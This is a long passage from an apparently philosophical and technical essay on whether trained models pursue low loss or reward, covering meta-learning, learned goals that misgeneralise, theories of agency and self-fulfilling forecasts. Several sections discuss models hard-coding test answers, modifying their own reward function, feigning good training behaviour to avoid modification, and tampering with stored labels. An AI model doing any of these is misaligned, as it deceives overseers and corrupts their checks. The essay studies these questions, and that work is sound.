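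Ringer accepted the distinction when a commenter raised it. He explained that he had used "selection pressure" towards a model to mean that such a model would score highly. He considers it very much an open question whether gradient descent is likely to reach it. Other commenters gave reasons why it might not. A model can score very well while all the models near it in parameter space score poorly, so that no gradual path leads to it. Gradient descent might also fail to reach a strategy that scores well only when the model carries it out well, because a slightly clumsy version would score badly and training would remove it early.

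Knowledge distillation, a common engineering technique, shows that ordinary training can miss a lower-loss version of a network. A small network trained on a larger network's output scores can reach a substantially lower loss than the same small network trained on the data from a random start until the loss stops falling.

One commenter suspects that the path training takes matters less in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning, because exact gradients in a space with very many dimensions nearly always offer some direction that lowers the loss, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's updates change what data it gets next. If this is right, Christiano's inference from "lower loss" to "training will learn it" is safer for supervised models. The inference still can't predict which model training will produce when the losses are equal, as they nearly were for McCoy and colleagues'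 100 copies of BERT.

### Learners inside the model

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that an algorithm that doesn't pursue reward can produce a model that does. His example is a choice between two levers. A simple network with no input, trained while the left lever gives the reward, learns to pull left. If the experimenters then stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling left. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns to adapt if its input includes the history of rewards and the levers sometimes swap during training. After a later swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then changes to the other, even though its parameters are now frozen.

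Bayes' theorem shows where a number like five could come from. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 1,000. Each pull without a payout is four times as likely after a swap as before one. Five in a row multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not.

Researchers call this meta-learning, because training has produced a model that itself learns. The recurrent network has a behavioural goal of pursuing reward, in that one can predict its choices by asking which lever probably gives a reward. It is less clear whether it has an internal goal. Gwern himself notes that, once the network has solved the problem, one could replace it with a one-line rule that sums the recent rewards and switches levers if the total is too low. Still, his example refutes any general claim that an update rule that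 only reinforces actions can't produce a model that pursues reward.

A next-token predictor can learn from the text it is reading, because each token it has to predict then appears in that text. For example, a model might be trained on many sequences of As and Bs, each from a source with its own fixed share of As, with all shares equally common. After seven As and three Bs from a new source, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives A a probability of 8/12, or 0.67. After 70 As and 30 Bs, the best probability is 71/102, or 0.70. A model that makes these predictions learns about the source while its parameters stay fixed, and its estimates get more accurate as the text goes on. The model can update its estimates this way without wanting to be accurate.

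Such internal learning can resemble training quite closely. One writer argued that it would be extremely hard for networks to implement an explicit optimisation algorithm, but withdrew this claim after a paper showed transformers doing so. The writer doubts that all of a transformer's outputs come from such a process, and considers gradient descent on an internal predictive objective much less dangerous than a general-purpose planner.

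Gwern thinks cross-entropy training can also lead to agency through imitation. People with goals wrote much of the text on the internet, and a large enough model with enough data will tend to become agent-like by imitating them. He expects this effect to disappear if the model is too small, is trained too briefly, or learns from text that agents didn't write. Any goals that arise this way would be the writers' goals, which seldom include achieving a low cross-entropy.

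### A learned goal that fits the training data

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the general case, in which a trained model may itself search for outputs that score well on an internal objective. Because training selected the model for low loss, this objective has to fit the loss reasonably well on the training data, but it can differ elsewhere. In a podcast interview (2021), Daniel Filan asked Hubinger what would happen if a model's learned goals differed from those its developers had used to select it.

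A supervised example needs a task in which search is useful, such as solving mazes. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next step on the shortest route to the exit from a picture of a maze with a marked position. Every exit in the training set has a green door, which is the only green thing in the maze. One network might search for the shortest route to the exit, and another for the shortest route to anything green. Both would have the same training loss. In a new maze with a brown door and a patch of green carpet, the network that searches for green would plan an efficient route to the carpet.

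Unlike the ruler detector, which gives a wrong answer when a ruler appears, the maze network keeps all its skill at planning and uses it to reach the wrong place. A few training mazes with brown doors would have exposed the error, and the gradient would have pushed against it, but the developers would have had to think of including them.

Chris van Merwijk, one of the paper's co-authors, told Turner that the paper already contained the basic point of his essay. Van Merwijk holds that a reward function affects a model only by reinforcing some of its computations and doesn't encode the model's goal, whether or not one calls the function an "objective". Turner accepted that the team had understood the mechanism. He still objected to the word "objective", because he thinks it leads people to reason about what training "selects for" when they should ask which computations an update strengthens.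 That part of the dispute is about vocabulary, since the maze network's goal is the same under either description.

### Low loss as a means

A model could also match its data as a means to some other goal. In a thought experiment from the debate over Turner's essay, aliens teach a captive human to predict their language. After each wrong answer, surgeons alter the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. The aliens carelessly leave the answer key in view, so the captive copies it, with an occasional deliberate mistake, and passes the test. The captive then turns out to be poor at prediction, or rebels. The captive had a very low loss in training but cared only about avoiding surgery and getting out.

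For a network to do the same, it would need a goal that reaches beyond its current output, and information that it is in training and that errors change its parameters. The captive had goals before training began, but a network starts with random parameters, so its goal would have to come from training. In pre-training, the causal mask also hides later tokens from a language model, so it can get a low loss only by predicting well or by memorising the text. Some researchers therefore demand very rigorous arguments before they accept that a system trained to imitate people would turn against them, since strong optimisation pressure is making it indistinguishable from a person. But that pressure applies to behaviour on the training data, where the captive's answers also looked excellent.

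The recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In December 2025, Turner reviewed the many reports of language models "hacking" their rewards, for example by hard-coding the answers to software tests. He classed almost all of these as specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, rather than as pursuit of the reward signal. He also cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

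This fits Turner's view, but he warns that researchers have no reliable way to test why a model took an action. A model that writes in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. The low rate of tampering isn't conclusive either, since a model that wanted to get through training unchanged might also leave the reward function alone.

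Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of supervised pre-training. He had argued that a system early in reinforcement learning has no concept of reward, so training can't strengthen thoughts about it. He no longer endorses this argument, because language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning starts. Their training text also includes the stereotype of the clever AI that always pursues its reward, and a model might come to act it out. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser. He would count himself wrong if ordinary training, without instructions to seek reward, produced a system that chose the reward signal over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and interfered with the signal to do so.

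## The view that the model has a function but no goal

A heart can do its job well or badly without wanting anything. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) puts image classifiers in the same category. On this view, training gives a supervised model a standard of success, much as natural selection gave one to the heart, but it doesn't give the model a goal.

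### How a history sets a standard

Every healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, explains the difference by history. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, so hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped. The noise did nothing to keep hearts in the population. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently.

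Some things persist because of their effects but have no function. Butlin repeats Boorse's counterexample of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea avoids this problem by naming particular processes that can create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both gradually build complex features and produce systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. Butlin applies this to neural networks, because training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others.

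Suppose the skin classifier has learned to detect rulers. Training strengthened the detector because, on photographs with rulers, it raised the probability of the label that the clinician had given. Judged by that history, the detector's function is to make the output agree with the clinician. The hospital, however, wanted to find cancers. When the classifier answers "malignant" for a harmless mole beside a ruler, the detector has worked properly even though the classifier has failed the hospital. This description doesn't require the network to want anything.

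### What triggers an answer and what wired it in

The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor.

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The triggering explanation is that the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. That doesn't explain why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather.

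For the skin classifier, the triggering explanation runs from the pixels through the ruler detector to the logit for "malignant", and the loss plays no part in it. The structuring explanation is that the optimiser strengthened the connection between the detector and that logit during training because this lowered the loss on the clinician's labels. So "it answered 'malignant' because that lowers the loss" can be true in the same way as "the door opened because the dog needed to go out". Both statements explain the wiring. The thermostat has no goal concerning the dog, and the classifier may likewise have no goal of lowering the loss.

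Dretske thought that some wiring deserves a more psychological description. In his account, an output is an action if it comes from an internal state by a route that meets three conditions:

1. Internal states of that type correlate with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce that kind of output when it is in such a state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

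Butlin illustrates the conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird happens to peck at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. This connection forms because the state correlates with red pellets, so the state acquires the function of indicating them. Dretske would say that the bird now believes there are red pellets in front of it. If the bird pecks at a red bead instead, the belief is false.

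He has a matching account of desire. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) summarises it as the view that a pure desire for a result is the tendency for connections like the bird's to form when a movement produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a later version by Timothy Schroeder, in which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

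Of the standard theories of desire, this one probably best supports the claim that a loss motivates a model. But the training program, not the network, represents the match between output and target and uses it to drive learning. One could say that the program and the network together have the desire, if learning from labels is close enough to learning from rewards. The desire would then end with training, and the network that the hospital installs would not have it. The encyclopedia entry also notes that these theories seem odd at first, because they allow a creature to have desires even if it can't move or feel.

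Ludwig objects to explaining actions by facts about learning. If you became convinced that somebody had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what they did by their reasons, though they would have almost no learning history. A similar objection applies to functions in networks. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact parameters of the skin classifier. That network would have no training history, so on this account its ruler detector would have no function, but it would classify every photograph as the trained network does. Because a function depends on how a mechanism came to be there, someone who knows the function still has to find out what the mechanism does.

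### What AlexNet's training lacks

Dretske required learning partly to exclude simple devices. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with the temperature and causes an output, and so does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that Dretske hadn't made clear why the connection must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin grants the requirement but thinks it isn't enough.

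His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet has learned to give "panda" a high probability when that pattern occurs, and training kept this connection because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, and few people would call it an agent.

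Butlin adds that the process behind an agent's outputs must be sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what they make possible later. It has to use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it has to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, does this. Imagine a game in which one opening move earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a position where the player can earn 10. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect after each move, and it shifts the estimate for the latest move towards

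R + γQ(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the next position, and γ is a discount factor, say 0.9. Once the program has found the 10 points, its estimate for the quiet opening climbs towards 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. It then prefers that opening to the one that earns a point immediately, and it does so because of where the opening leads.

AlexNet's training contains nothing like the second term, because the next photograph is the same whatever AlexNet answered.

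In Butlin's view, a system can learn from rewards rather than labels and still not be an agent. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best gets a reward for every choice, but he generally doesn't count it as an agent because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. He does count Monte Carlo control, which plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each move. This method never records which position follows which, but its averages still depend on that order.

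In Butlin's terms, functions belong to features of a system, while goals belong to the whole system, because the whole system goes through an episode. A program that has learned to play a video game has features with functions and also the goal of a high score, whereas AlexNet has only the functions. This notion of a goal is deliberately thin. It doesn't describe what it is for a person to have an aim in mind, and Butlin leaves open whether the account would give sensible results for animals and plants. In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues for something richer in systems that search ahead using a model of their environment, which he thinks may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

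### Language models and the unit of output

Language models look like a harder case, because each token they generate becomes part of their next input. Butlin answers that this happens only when the model is in use. In pre-training the text is fixed, so the model can't learn to pick a token for its effect on later ones.

Butlin also considers beam search, a procedure that some translation programs use to compare whole sentences before producing any output. Suppose the program gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "A" a probability of 0.4, but the best complete sentence that begins with "The" has a probability of 0.18 and the best that begins with "A" has 0.36. A program that picked the most likely word at each step would start with "The", while beam search selects the sentence with "A". It seems to choose a less likely first word for the sake of a more likely sentence. He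 denies that this is agency, because the program's output is the whole sentence, which it doesn't select for its effect on any later input.

This makes the verdict depend on what counts as one output, so chatbots are hard to classify. In RLHF, a model typically writes a complete reply and gets a single reward for it. If each token is an output, earlier tokens shape later inputs and the reward comes at the end of the episode, so the training meets Butlin's condition. If the whole reply is the output and the next prompt comes from a fixed list, the model is in the same position as the program with the slot machines. The training computations are the same under both descriptions. Only training on longer exchanges, in which a reply changes what the user or a software tool sends back, meets the condition under both.

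### Supervised copies of agents

Anyone with a good game-playing program can record its positions and moves, then train a second network on the records by supervised learning. The second network may play just as well. Butlin holds that it isn't an agent, because its training never used information about where moves lead. That information explains why the records contain those moves, but the training program only compared the second network's moves with the recorded ones.

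If the copy matched the original in every parameter, Butlin's account would make one network an agent and the other not, though they would play the same move in every position. Butlin accepts this kind of result. He says that agency depends on a system's history and not just on its current dispositions, and he would deny agency to a perfect replica of a living adult if the replica had formed by chance. This is a coherent position about what agency is, but it can't help anyone predict how the two networks will differ in behavior, because they won't. Real copies match the original only on positions like the recorded ones, so their history is useful as evidence about how they will play in other positions.

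The maze network that searches for anything green is a harder case for this view. Like the copied game-player, it was trained only on labelled examples, never on the consequences of its outputs. But Butlin allows that agency can come through reasoning as well as learning. He imagines a chatbot, built on a language model, that predicts how a user would respond to various replies, evaluates the resulting conversations, and picks a reply accordingly. He thinks it could take actions for their instrumental value. The maze network would choose corridors in much the same way. If this kind of reasoning is enough, supervised training can produce a system with a goal, and we would have to look inside a network to find out whether it has one.

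Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, also challenges the boundary, arguing that supervised learning is the central ingredient in many systems that don't appear to use it. Image generators learn to predict the noise that a program has added to a picture. Chess programs learn to predict how promising a position is, using later positions and results as targets. In the Q-learning example, R + γQ(s′, a′) serves as a label for the current estimate, and a network can learn to match it by gradient descent, just as AlexNet learns to match the label "panda".

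Butlin could agree with nearly all of this, and he notes that the two kinds of training are similar here. AlexNet's target comes from a fixed file, whereas the chess program's target contains information about the position its last move led to. His distinction therefore still holds as a claim about where the targets come from, though it is less natural as a claim about two kinds of learning mechanism.

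Rothschild also distinguishes the slow process that trains a network from what the finished network does. An image generator trains on single steps of noise removal, but in use it runs many steps in a loop. Gradual error correction also trains language models, yet they can work through a problem in a way that looks much more like reasoning than conditioning. So the fact that training corrected only one output at a time is weak evidence that the network has no goals.

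### Would it adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this test, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on an icy floor with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters then put the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse switches sides after enough trials to learn this, that is evidence that it was going right to get the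 cheese. Kenton and colleagues use such experiments in an algorithm that identifies which variables in a causal diagram are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether one includes the process that made it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat a policy from reinforcement learning and its training process the same way, since the policy generally can't adapt without further training.

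The skin classifier on its own fails this test, since its answers wouldn't change if the hospital began to use "malignant" to mean "harmless". Retraining the classifier on new labels would change its answers, so the classifier together with its training process passes. The table applies the criteria to four systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss two of them, the thermostat and the frozen policy.

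| System | Dretske | Butlin | Kenton and colleagues: system alone | Kenton and colleagues: with the process that made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Image classifier | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Supervised copy of a game-player | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent |
| Game-player trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | Agent | Agent | Generally not an agent | Agent |

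Freezing the parameters doesn't always prevent adaptation. Gwern's recurrent network, which switches levers after a few pulls without a payout, would pass the test by itself. A language model might pass too if it used a software tool differently after reading that the tool's function had changed.

For a plain classifier, including the training process recovers much of what people mean when they say that the model wants a low loss. The network, data and optimiser together adapt to match the labels, but the hospital receives only the network. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead leaves out how a machine was created and asks whether one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs in a decision problem that it is solving. That test is permissive, since even a machine with no outputs can pass it.

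### Goals as useful descriptions

For Dennett, whether something is an agent depends on how well the intentional stance works on it. To take this stance towards a system is to predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. If the predictions are good, the system has goals in the only sense that Dennett thinks we need. Training history doesn't matter, so the two identical game-players either both have goals or both lack them. But one can also take the stance towards a thermostat, by assuming that it wants the room warm, or towards a classifier, by assuming that it wants to give the right label.

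In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett thinks we can learn something from describing a thermostat in terms of goals, but that there is also something wrong with doing so, since a single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does that we might describe that way. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and goals is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

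This condition gives different results for different classifiers. If the only oddity in the skin classifier's answers is that rulers raise the probability of "malignant", then "it responds to rulers" accounts for the evidence, and "it wants to agree with the clinician" adds nothing. But if its answers also follow the clinician's many other quirks, agreement with the clinician would connect facts that look unrelated, and calling it the classifier's goal would start to be justified. This would be a behavioural goal, because Bennett's condition doesn't require the network to represent the clinician.

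In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The measure starts from a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. It predicts how a system would behave if it pursued those values with some degree of consistency, and scores how much better this prediction matches the actual behaviour than random guessing would.

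A classifier answers "malignant" to all 200 ruler photographs. If the utility function gives a point for agreeing with the clinician, the classifier's answers can be predicted every time, and the score approaches 0.693 nats per photograph, the highest possible with two answers. If it gives a point for the true diagnosis, the classifier's answers are correct on only 150 photographs. The best prediction is then that the classifier gives the true diagnosis with probability 0.75, and the score is about 0.131, assuming that the photograph determines the diagnosis. By this measure, even a plain classifier is somewhat goal-directed, and much more towards the clinician's opinion than towards the truth.

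A utility function that gives a point for answering "malignant" whenever there is a ruler would also score 0.693 on these photographs, so further evidence is needed to tell which of the two goals the classifier has. Its answers on the second clinician's photographs are one example of such evidence.

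## Would a model change the world to make its predictions accurate?

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecasts and readers act on them. A system that wanted a low loss could get one by forecasting better or by using its forecasts to steer events towards outcomes that are easy to forecast. A system that merely predicts would have no reason to influence events this way.

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, a start-up is building a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about. An engineer worries that if the machine minimises its error, it might come to prefer self-fulfilling predictions, which are more likely to come true because they are announced.

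A prediction can fulfil itself without anybody intending it to. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who point out that a bad credit score raises a person's borrowing costs and so makes insolvency more likely. Even a very simple scoring formula could have this effect. The question here is whether a model would choose a forecast because making it would help it come true.

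### A forecast that can start a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, the probability of a run is 0.30 if the published forecast is below 0.5, and 0.98 otherwise.

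| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.765 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.519 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

The forecasts 0.30 and 0.98 are both self-consistent, because each is correct once the newspaper has published it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty. A forecaster that wants a low loss predicts the run by choosing 0.98, because its expected loss is then 0.098, compared with 0.611 at 0.30. It would even prefer the badly wrong forecast of 0.60 to the correct forecast of 0.30.

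An honest forecaster with no preference between the two fixed points might also publish 0.98, so seeing the system publish it wouldn't show that the system wanted a low loss. Checking its accuracy wouldn't help either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

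A better test changes which outcome is easy to predict. Suppose that a forecast below 0.5 now calms depositors enough to make the probability of a run 0.02, while a higher forecast makes it 0.70. The fixed points are 0.02 and 0.70, with expected losses of 0.098 and 0.611. A forecaster that understood the change and was motivated to get a low loss would switch to forecasting 0.02. One motivated only to be correct could stay above 0.5 and publish 0.70.

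### Training that takes the outcome as given

If the newspaper trains its model on a fixed file of past cases, the model's outputs can't affect the file, and the lowest loss comes from matching the frequency of runs in it. If that frequency is 0.60, the newspaper will publish a forecast of 0.60, which will raise the probability of a run to 0.98. The forecast will be wrong because training didn't adjust the model to account for the effect of its own forecasts.

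The newspaper might instead keep training the model on what happens after each forecast. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is the model's probability minus the label. If the published forecast is 0.40, runs follow 30% of the time, so the average slope is 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 and the next step lowers the forecast. If the published forecast is 0.60, runs follow 98% of the time, so the average slope is 0.60 − 0.98 = −0.38 and the next step raises it. With small enough steps, the forecast settles at 0.30 if it started below 0.5 and at 0.98 if it started at 0.5 or above. Neither slope calculation compares the loss at 0.30 with the loss at 0.98.

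Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this kind of training converges to a fixed point if it starts near enough. In their own version of the bank run, the probability that the bank gets into trouble rises smoothly with the forecast, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the frequency it produced leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any starting point above it.

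A myopic predictor, which ignores the effect of its outputs on later predictions, isn't automatically safe here. Announcing the run helps cause it, which makes the forecast accurate and lowers today's loss. A forecaster that minimises only today's loss could therefore still announce the run. Ordinary training doesn't favour that choice, because the gradient treats the outcome as fixed.

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski considers whether a network would learn to influence later examples. Suppose a slightly worse answer on Monday would raise that day's loss by 0.05 but make Tuesday's question much easier, lowering Tuesday's loss by 1.00. Monday's update pushes against the worse answer. Tuesday's update strengthens whatever computation made use of the easy question, which may be in a different part of the network. The part that makes later questions easier therefore tends to lose influence,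 while other parts can be strengthened by its effects. Demski thinks a network could still learn to manipulate later examples if the same part happened to both make questions easier and make use of them, but he expects this to be fragile.

Most reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem by giving Monday's action credit for Tuesday's reward. Butlin's criterion for agency depends on the same difference, namely whether training used information about how outputs affect later inputs.

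### Retraining can make the loss worse

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that affect their own data. It distinguishes two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it brings about. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that the stable model brings about, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. In the bank-run example, 0.30 and 0.98 are both stable, but only 0.98 is optimal.

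They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition on curvature, but the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that retraining has reached stable points with them too.

When the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam. If the model first forecasts 1, the event doesn't happen, and retraining changes the forecast to 0. The event then happens, so retraining changes the forecast back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The squared error is 1 every time, the worst possible. A forecaster that wanted a low loss would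 stay at 0.5, with an error of 0.25.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest loss when its influence is taken into account. These results count strongly against the idea that repeated supervised training must push a model to exploit its influence. They don't apply to every training procedure, because some do compare the losses that follow from different forecasts.

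### Exaggerating to get a lower loss

A forecaster that wants a low loss may also do best with an inaccurate forecast. In a numerical version of another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 plus 0.2 times the published forecast. If the model first publishes 0.5, heads comes up 70% of the time. Retraining then moves the forecast to 0.70, 0.74, 0.748 and eventually 0.75, which is accurate because heads then comes up 75% of the time.

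With squared error as the loss, a forecast of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.1875. If the model publishes 0.833, the true probability of heads is only 0.767, but the expected loss falls to 0.183. The exaggeration makes the forecast a little less accurate but the coin slightly more predictable, and the second effect is larger. If we could rule out ordinary errors, a consistent exaggeration of this kind would be some evidence that a system had optimised for low loss, unlike the choice between two correct forecasts of a bank run.

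Oesterheld and colleagues show that this applies to every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. These rules give the best expected score to honest probabilities when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Cross-entropy, with its sign reversed, is one of them. For every such rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. If one draws the relation between forecasts and outcomes at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

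They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities, each a list of five numbers, averaged 0.10. These were toy situations in which outcomes depended linearly on forecasts, so the average is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

The theory of scoring rules mostly left such cases out. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the omission back to a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that nobody involved can influence the event. A better scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. If the forecast's influence is bounded, rules constructed by Oesterheld and colleagues can keep the error as small as one likes, but they make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities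 than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no proper scoring rule can limit the error this way in general when there are three or more outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proposes another class of scoring rules for two outcomes, which discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

### Choosing among whole models

Suppose the newspaper has editions in two similar cities and trains a separate model for each on local outcomes. One model settles at 0.30 and the other at 0.98. After a year, the publisher keeps the model with the lower average loss and uses it in both cities. The publisher has chosen the model that causes bank runs, although the gradient never favoured it for causing them.

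Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings can have the same effect if it ranks the resulting models by their total score in a world that the models influence. Some reinforcement learning methods can also have this effect, because they try various forecasts and learn the loss that follows each one.

| Training set-up | What it compares | Result in the bank-run example |
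|---|---|---|
| Fixed file of past cases | Forecasts with outcomes that they couldn't affect | The frequency in the file |
| Gradient steps on new outcomes | Each forecast with the outcome that followed, taken as given | 0.30 or 0.98, depending on the start |
| Learning the score that follows each forecast | The losses after different forecasts | 0.98, if it tries forecasts on both sides of 0.5 |
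| Selection among whole models | The losses of models that each affected their own data | 0.98, if some model publishes it |

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that the learning system causes in the data. An incentive for such a change is hidden if the change would improve performance but the system doesn't learn to make it.

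Their supervised test has two random targets, both with an average of zero, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected loss on the current step. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. With squared error, predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 raises the expected loss on the current step by about 0.25. If the other target's variance is 1, it also lowers the expected loss on the next step by 1. A model fails the test if it learns to accept the higher loss now in exchange for the lower loss later.

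Models trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of models from the best 20%. The loss function stayed the same, but many models failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. If one model happens to predict more than 0.5, its next loss is lower, so population-based training copies it.

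Failures occurred even when the procedure replaced models after every step, which seems too soon for a long-term benefit to count. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a model's predictions are correlated from one step to the next. A model that predicts more than 0.5 now probably also did so on the previous step, so its target is already easy when the procedure ranks it.

A similar effect appeared in a reinforcement learning test that involved no selection among models. An agent could give up 0.5 points in the current round to gain 1 point in the next, but it was set to value only the current round, so it should never have made the trade. With Q-learning, it did so 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, apparently because the reward it saw after each choice depended partly on its having made the same choice before. Setting a learner to value only the current reward therefore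 doesn't guarantee that it will act that way.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the models between separate copies of the environment, so that a model's sacrifice benefited whichever model came next. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training, with some exceptions in small populations.

It didn't work well in their larger simulation, a news service that predicts which article each user will click. Users become more interested in topics they see at the top of the page, and those who dislike the top article visit less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, and it changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It also caused more change than ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, but only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built this drift into the simulation, so both methods produced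 some. The experiment shows that selection can increase the drift in a small network with simulated users.

### Influence that training didn't reward

A trained model might try to influence events even if its training never favoured doing so. Hubinger and colleagues listed, as one candidate for what training might produce, an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run. On a fixed dataset, such an agent gains nothing by trying to influence events, so it may give the same outputs as a plain predictor and have the same loss. In that case, inductive bias would determine which of the two training produced, and they would differ only when somebody published their forecasts. Demski accepts this limit to his argument, noting that an internal optimiser could give short-sighted answers in training while having longer-term values.

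In the comments on Demski's essay, Wei Dai suggested that a capable model that cared about the stored loss or label might tamper with how its current answer is scored. It might output a string that exploits a flaw in the program reading it, and so overwrite that value. Another commenter found this very unlikely. He expected learned goals to be simple and easy to specify from the model's inputs, as pain is for animals, whereas caring about a memory location requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai replied that models with such simple goals would score worse on sufficiently varied data, so enough training might replace those goals.

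A third commenter described how the goal could change later. Suppose a model starts with the goal of giving accurate answers and then learns that a certain memory location always holds the accurate answer. Since the two always agree, its goal might shift to matching whatever that location holds. All of this is speculation about systems far more capable than those Krueger and colleagues tested, and it assumes that the model has an internal goal.

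### Planning for later words

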